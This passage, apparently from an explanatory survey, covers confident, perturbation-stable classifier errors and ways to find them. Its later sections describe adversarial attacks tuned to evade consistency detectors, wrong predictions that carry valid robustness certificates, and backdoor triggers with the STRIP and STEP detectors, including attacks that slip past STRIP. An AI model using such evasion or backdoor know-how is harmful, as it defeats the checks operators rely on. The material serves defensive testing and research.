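A flip requires R to be at least as large as the margin, so a certified prediction can flip only if its R is greater than q. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its R is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds q is at most 5%. This guarantees that at most 5% of all images are both certified and flipped by one of the tested perturbations.

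| Level β | Share certified | Certified and flipped | Accuracy, certified | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | less than 0.01% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The guarantee held comfortably in all 84 evaluations. But at the 5% level, about 1 in 100 certified predictions was wrong, and almost all of those errors were stable. The proof doesn't use the right answer, so the method needs no labels but also can't limit errors. The certified predictions are highly accurate because their margins are large, and an operator could get the same accuracy by accepting the same number of predictions with the highest margins.

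The share of certified predictions also varies. At the 5% level, the rule certified 63.5% of transformers' predictions on STL-10 but only 1.2% of convolutional networks' predictions on CIFAR-10. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it certified less than 1%.

### Changes that should alter the answer

A flip exposes an error because two inputs with the same true class get different labels. The classifier also makes an error if it gives the same label to two inputs with different true classes, because at least one label is wrong. This second test can catch a Type I error even though the prediction is stable.

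Suppose someone rewrites the football story so that the club only plays a match and sells no shares. The classifier labels both versions Sports with 97% confidence, so the share sale evidently doesn't affect the label. Since the two versions belong under different topics, one of the labels must be wrong.

The difficulty is knowing that the edit changed the true class. Someone who is sure that removing the share sale turns a Business story into a Sports story already knows that the original's correct label is Business. The test saves labelling work only when a general rule guarantees the change. For example, adding "not" to a simple sentence such as "the film is good" reverses the correct sentiment label, whatever it was.

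The rule also doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. A classifier may label the original correctly and fail on the edited copy, as the digit classifier described earlier did when it still labeled a 3 as a 3 after the edits had turned it into an 8. A match is therefore a reason to check the original label, but it doesn't prove that the label is wrong. A match also shows which features the classifier ignores, and a developer can use that to find other inputs at risk.

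### Disagreement between models

A second classifier can expose a stable error if it gives a different answer, since at most one of the two can be right. Suppose an operator runs a second news classifier on the 780 stories that passed both checks. It repeats the first classifier's wrong label on 12 of the 30 Type I errors and disagrees with 40 of the 750 correct predictions. Sending every disagreement to an editor leaves 722 stories with 12 errors. The residual error rate falls from 3.8% to 1.7%, at the cost of 58 deferrals, 40 of them unnecessary. (These figures are invented too.)

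Checking for disagreement between the two classifiers cannot remove the last 12 errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, the classifiers would rarely choose the same wrong topic. But two models trained on the same archive may both learn that club names mean Sports, and both will misfile the share sale. To expose such errors, the second model has to have learned something different, which may require different training data.

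Superficial differences between classifiers helped little in Kalita and Singh's ensembles, each of which consisted of five final layers trained on top of the same frozen network. The ensemble's confidence had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single classifier. Fully independent networks would probably do better, but they also share errors. All 66 of Guo's classifiers misclassified some of the same correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, though they may not all have chosen the same wrong class. The two language models that Tan and colleagues compared seldom repeated the same wrong answer.

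### Searching with a small labelling budget

If labels are necessary but expensive, testers have to choose which predictions to label. In the worked example, checking 50 of the 780 stories at random would reveal about two Type I errors. A directed search, which uses each label to decide where to look next, is meant to find more errors with the same number of labels.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, proposed the first algorithm for this. Their main example is a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats, which then confidently labels white dogs as cats. Such errors tend to occur in clusters, so finding one white dog is a good reason to check similar images. The search works as follows:

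1. Choose a class in which false positives are costly, and collect the predictions of that class above a confidence threshold.
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description.
3. Label one random member of each group.
4. After that, take the next member from the group with the highest total of two numbers: its average payoff so far and a bonus for groups that are still uncertain.
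5. Stop when the labelling budget runs out.

Finding an error earns a payoff of 1, minus a charge for the cost of the label. Each label leaves fewer unlabelled members in a group, so earlier results gradually count for less. If a group had 30 unlabelled members at an earlier result and has 15 now, that result gets half weight.

With the cat and dog images, the search repeatedly sampled from a group of brown dogs and a group of white chihuahuas, until the chihuahua group ran out. It used fewer labels on white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested film reviews, sentences labelled as fact or opinion, and book reviews classified by a model trained on electronics reviews. Their rule for choosing groups did best on three of the four datasets and slightly worse than a similar rule on the book reviews.

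The method does not use stability, so it could search the 780 stories directly. But it would do better than random checking only if the Type I errors form clusters and the available features can describe them, for example by distinguishing stories about club finances from match reports.

Bennette and colleagues object to how such searches keep score. Lakkaraju and colleagues counted every error above 65% confidence, and a calibrated classifier gets about 30% of its predictions wrong at 70% confidence. A search can therefore look successful just by choosing the least confident predictions available. Bennette and colleagues instead divide the number of errors found by the number expected:

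discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the labelled predictions

Fifty predictions at 90% confidence should contain five errors, so finding 20 gives a ratio of found to expected errors of 4. In tests with a budget of 50 labels, the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues had a ratio of about 1 on the cat and dog images, as did random checking. Searching by adversarial distance had a ratio of about 4 after 20 labels and more than 2 after 50. It also had the highest ratio on photographs of faces and of shoes.

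Adversarial distance has a drawback for this purpose because it relies on stability. It ranks predictions by how easily they flip for their confidence, with the easiest first, so the errors deepest inside a wrong region come last. The top-ranked predictions can still be Type I errors if mild perturbations miss the nearby boundary. The falling ratio suggests that the best candidates run out quickly.

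People can also search for these errors without an algorithm choosing each item. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a method by Vandenhof that first learns simple rules to approximate a model's confident predictions. Crowdworkers then look for an example that breaks a rule. If the rule were "a story that names a football club is about Sports", a worker might think of a story about a club selling shares. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, retraining a language model on synthetic examples reduced the number of confident errors on a task about matching questions with answers.

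A directed search oversamples errors by design, so it can't measure the Type I rate. A tester who also wants that rate should use part of the test budget on randomly chosen stories.

The random part can also help decide when to stop checking. The Good–Turing estimate, a method from the 1950s for counting unseen species, can estimate the chance that the next story reveals a new kind of error. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of stories checked. Suppose 1,000 random stories contain eight kinds of Type I error, such as club finances filed under Sports, and three of those kinds appear only once. The estimated chance is then 3 in 1,000.

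That estimate assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so a tester who recalculates after each story and stops at the first low value may stop too soon. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with an upper limit that stays valid whenever the tester stops. Li, Hays and colleagues tested the limit on records of AI coding agents, not on classifiers. Someone still has to judge whether outputs are failures, although an imperfect automated judge can reduce the work. The limit covers only kinds of failure that the tester hasn't seen yet, so it excludes known kinds that nobody has fixed, however often they occur.

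## Can an attacker cause them on purpose?

A standard adversarial attack makes a classifier confident and wrong by changing an input only slightly. The wrong label may or may not survive a perturbation test.

Kalita and Singh attacked 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 test images in each run. They changed each pixel by at most 2, 4 or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. In the table, AUROC measures how well each score ranks untouched images above attacked ones.

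| Score | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score, six perturbations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Label stability alone | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score, faint noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of the network's internal representation | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At 8 steps, an attacked image had higher confidence than an untouched one about 98% of the time. Accepting only confident predictions would therefore favour the attacked images. The consistency score still separated the two groups because blurring or compressing an image partly removes the attacker's changes.

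The choice of perturbation matters even more for attacked images than for ordinary ones. When tested with faint noise alone, attacked images looked more stable than untouched ones at 4 and 8 steps. This fits the finding by Sutton and colleagues that random noise rarely moves an input across even a nearby decision boundary. A tester who used only noise could count many attacked images as Type I errors when a slight blur would have shown their predictions to be unstable.

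Kalita and Singh don't report how many attacked images kept their label on all six copies, but the AUROC of label stability sets an upper limit. An attacked image whose label never changed has the highest possible stability, so an untouched image can at best tie with it, and a tie counts as half. The share of attacked images whose label never changed therefore can't exceed 2 × (1 − AUROC), which is 48%, 45% and 58% for the three attack strengths. At the two lower strengths, more than half of the attacked images must have changed label at least once, so they can't be Type I errors.

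### When the attacker also wants stability

That attack did not take the perturbation test into account. Kalita and Singh also tried one designed to produce a wrong label that stays the same under the six perturbations. They ran it on four of the networks, with no weight, some weight or heavy weight on stability.

| Pixel limit | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of the consistency score |
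|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | None | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4 steps | Some | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4 steps | Heavy | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8 steps | None | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8 steps | Some | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8 steps | Heavy | 9% | 0.05 |

With the heavy weight, attacked images became more stable than untouched ones, but few attacks changed the prediction. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can fool the network or keep the image stable, but can rarely do both.

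The two lowest AUROC figures are hard to interpret because most of the images behind them are failed attacks. Assuming the comparison includes every attacked image, 94% of those at 4 steps kept their original prediction and became more stable. The overall AUROC could be 0.09 even if the score detected the successful attacks perfectly, because an AUROC of 1 for those and 0.03 for the failed ones gives 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.03, or about 0.09. At 8 steps, 9% of attacks succeeded and the overall AUROC was 0.05, so the AUROC for the successful attacks could be at most 0.05 / 0.09, or about 0.56, even if the failed ones contributed nothing. That is close to chance, so at least some of these attacks probably produced wrong predictions about as stable as ordinary ones.

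The middle setting may be more useful to an attacker. At 8 steps, 86% of attacks still worked, and the score detected them less well than it detected the plain attack. The number of these that would pass a test allowing no flips is unknown.

The experiment used one attack method on four small networks, and Kalita and Singh don't claim that the networks are robust. They note that detectors often look convincing until someone designs an attack to evade them. A better attack might weaken the trade-off between fooling the network and staying stable. They also don't report how well the internal representation, their best detector against the plain attack, works against the stability-seeking one.

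### Wrong predictions with valid certificates

An attacker has more options if they can make large changes to an image that are hard to notice, such as a smooth shift in shading. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) used such changes to produce wrong predictions that came with certificates of robustness.

A certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of an input x. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) writes this condition as f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the permitted set around x. The condition doesn't include the true label, so a wrong prediction can meet it, as with the no-flip certificate described earlier.

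Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates for large networks:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify the copies and return the most common label.
3. Make a cautious estimate of p, the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If p is not above one half, return no answer.
4. Otherwise, certify the label within the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

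Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5, the radius R is 0.64 when p is 90% and 1.16 when p is 99%. A slight change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the most common label can't change until the input has moved at least as far as R. The guarantee covers the most common label, not the network's answer on any single copy.

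*Position* (2025), a paper on certificates and security, describes the guarantee as invariance under additive perturbations. Distance is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and this doesn't always match what people notice. By a rough conversion from Kalita and Singh's measurements, rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph by two degrees moves it about 2 units, well beyond the typical radius in the next table. A certified wrong prediction could therefore still change in an ordinary perturbation test.

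Ghiasi and colleagues compared the average radius for unaltered images with the average for attacked images that the classifier got wrong.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
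| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong predictions had larger certified radii at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were about the same at the lowest noise level and much smaller at the other two, although the paper describes the attacked radii as larger on average. The ImageNet attack tried only ten wrong classes per image, so a wider search might have found larger radii. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius.

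Researchers also attacked classifiers that certify a prediction if they calculate that no change to the pixels within a set limit can alter it. With a limit of 8 steps per pixel, these classifiers gave correct, certified predictions for about 28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and wrong, certified predictions for about 33% of attacked images.

These certificates correctly guarantee that no input within the radius gets a different label, but they aren't evidence that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that certificates can't distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, because both can be certified. It also found that certificates can help an attacker. An attack that used them produced smaller successful changes than comparable attacks 74% more often.

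Newer defences have not solved the problem. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) obtained certificates for wrong labels on ImageNet with much smaller changes than Ghiasi and colleagues had used. Their attacker had full access to the classifier and changed only selected parts of each image. The certified radii were often at least as large as those of the original images. They tested ordinary randomized smoothing, a group of three networks, and a system that removes noise from each copy before classifying it. The last held up best. Forcing a particular wrong label was possible, but harder than forcing any wrong label.

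### Backdoors and unusual stability

An attacker who can tamper with training can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the classifier return the attacker's chosen class whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image. The attacker can reuse the trigger instead of working out a new change for each input. Without the trigger, the classifier behaves normally.

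In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier with a backdoor of this kind. It got 98.86% of ordinary digits right, slightly more than the 98.62% of a classifier without the backdoor, so a test on ordinary digits would not have revealed the backdoor. When they added the square, it classified 99.86% of digits as 7.

Their defence uses the trigger's strength against it:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of 100 other images, chosen at random.
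2. Classify the blends and measure how uncertain the classifier is about each one.
3. Average the results, and flag the image if the average is unusually low.

A normal classifier's predictions should vary when an 8 is blended with different digits, such as a 3 or a 5. If the 8 carries the trigger, the classifier predicts 7 every time, which is suspicious because the blends damage or replace the content that determines the true class. For the same reason, these blends are not perturbations in the sense used for Type I errors.

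Entropy measures the classifier's uncertainty. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 3.3 when ten classes share it equally. Gao and colleagues average the entropy of the individual blends, so their score reflects how unsure the classifier is about each blend, not whether its labels differ between blends. If the classifier labelled one blend 3 and another 5, both with complete certainty, the score would be 0. The method works because blends usually leave a normal classifier unsure.

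With a threshold set to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean images, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with the square trigger and none with a heart-shaped one. It also missed no triggered images in tests on CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. Each test used 2,000 triggered images, so zero misses puts the true miss rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Even so, most alarms would be false if triggers were rare. If one image in 10,000 had a trigger, a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 100 false alarms for each real one.

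A backdoor need not make predictions unusually stable. Gao and colleagues say STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes, because the prediction then also depends on the rest of the image. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) showed that an attacker who plans for STRIP can make triggered images pass its check.

Recent papers still use the idea. *DetectViT* (2026), which looks for backdoors in the attention patterns of image transformers, uses several methods based on prediction stability as baselines. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for two opposite signs in speech classifiers. It mixes other sounds into a recording, which should change the label, and separately distorts the recording in ways that preserve its meaning, which should not. Recordings with a trigger tend to keep their label too often when mixed and lose it too easily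 when distorted.

STEP needs only the predicted labels and some clean recordings for comparison. Across seven kinds of backdoor, its average AUROC was 0.979. At the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, both averaged 4.5%. Wang and colleagues say that detectors that look only for unusually stable predictions fail on triggers that change a recording's meaning or alter the whole sound, for example by changing its pitch.

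An error caused by a backdoor isn't always a Type I error. If a slight distortion disables the trigger, the label changes, and an ordinary perturbation test exposes the error. If the trigger survives every mild change, the label stays the same, and only a change that should alter the answer can reveal the error. An operator who worries about backdoors therefore has reason to run both kinds of test, and to treat it as a warning if the label changes after a mild distortion or stays the same when it should change.

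### Why a count on natural inputs sets no limit

The Type I rate from a labelled test describes inputs that nobody has chosen to cause errors. Suppose that attackers send a share a of all inputs, and that a share s of theirs end up as Type I errors. If r is the rate on natural inputs, the overall rate is

(1 − a) × r + a × s

The news classifier in the worked example had a Type I error rate of 3.0%. If 5% of its stories came from attackers and half of those succeeded, the rate would rise to 5.4%, which is above the 95% interval of 2.1% to 4.3%. The test provides no information about what share of stories will come from attackers, and little about how often those stories will succeed.

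Some attackers can cause Type I errors without altering an input. If a spam filter makes a Type I error on a phishing email, the attacker can send that email to thousands of people. It could then become the filter's most common error in use, even though it counts as only one error among many inputs in the test set.

A tester can measure s for a particular attack by running the attack on labelled inputs and counting how many become confident, stable errors. The tester should report the result separately from the natural rate and state which attack was used and how large the changes could be, since a stronger attack may cause more of these errors.
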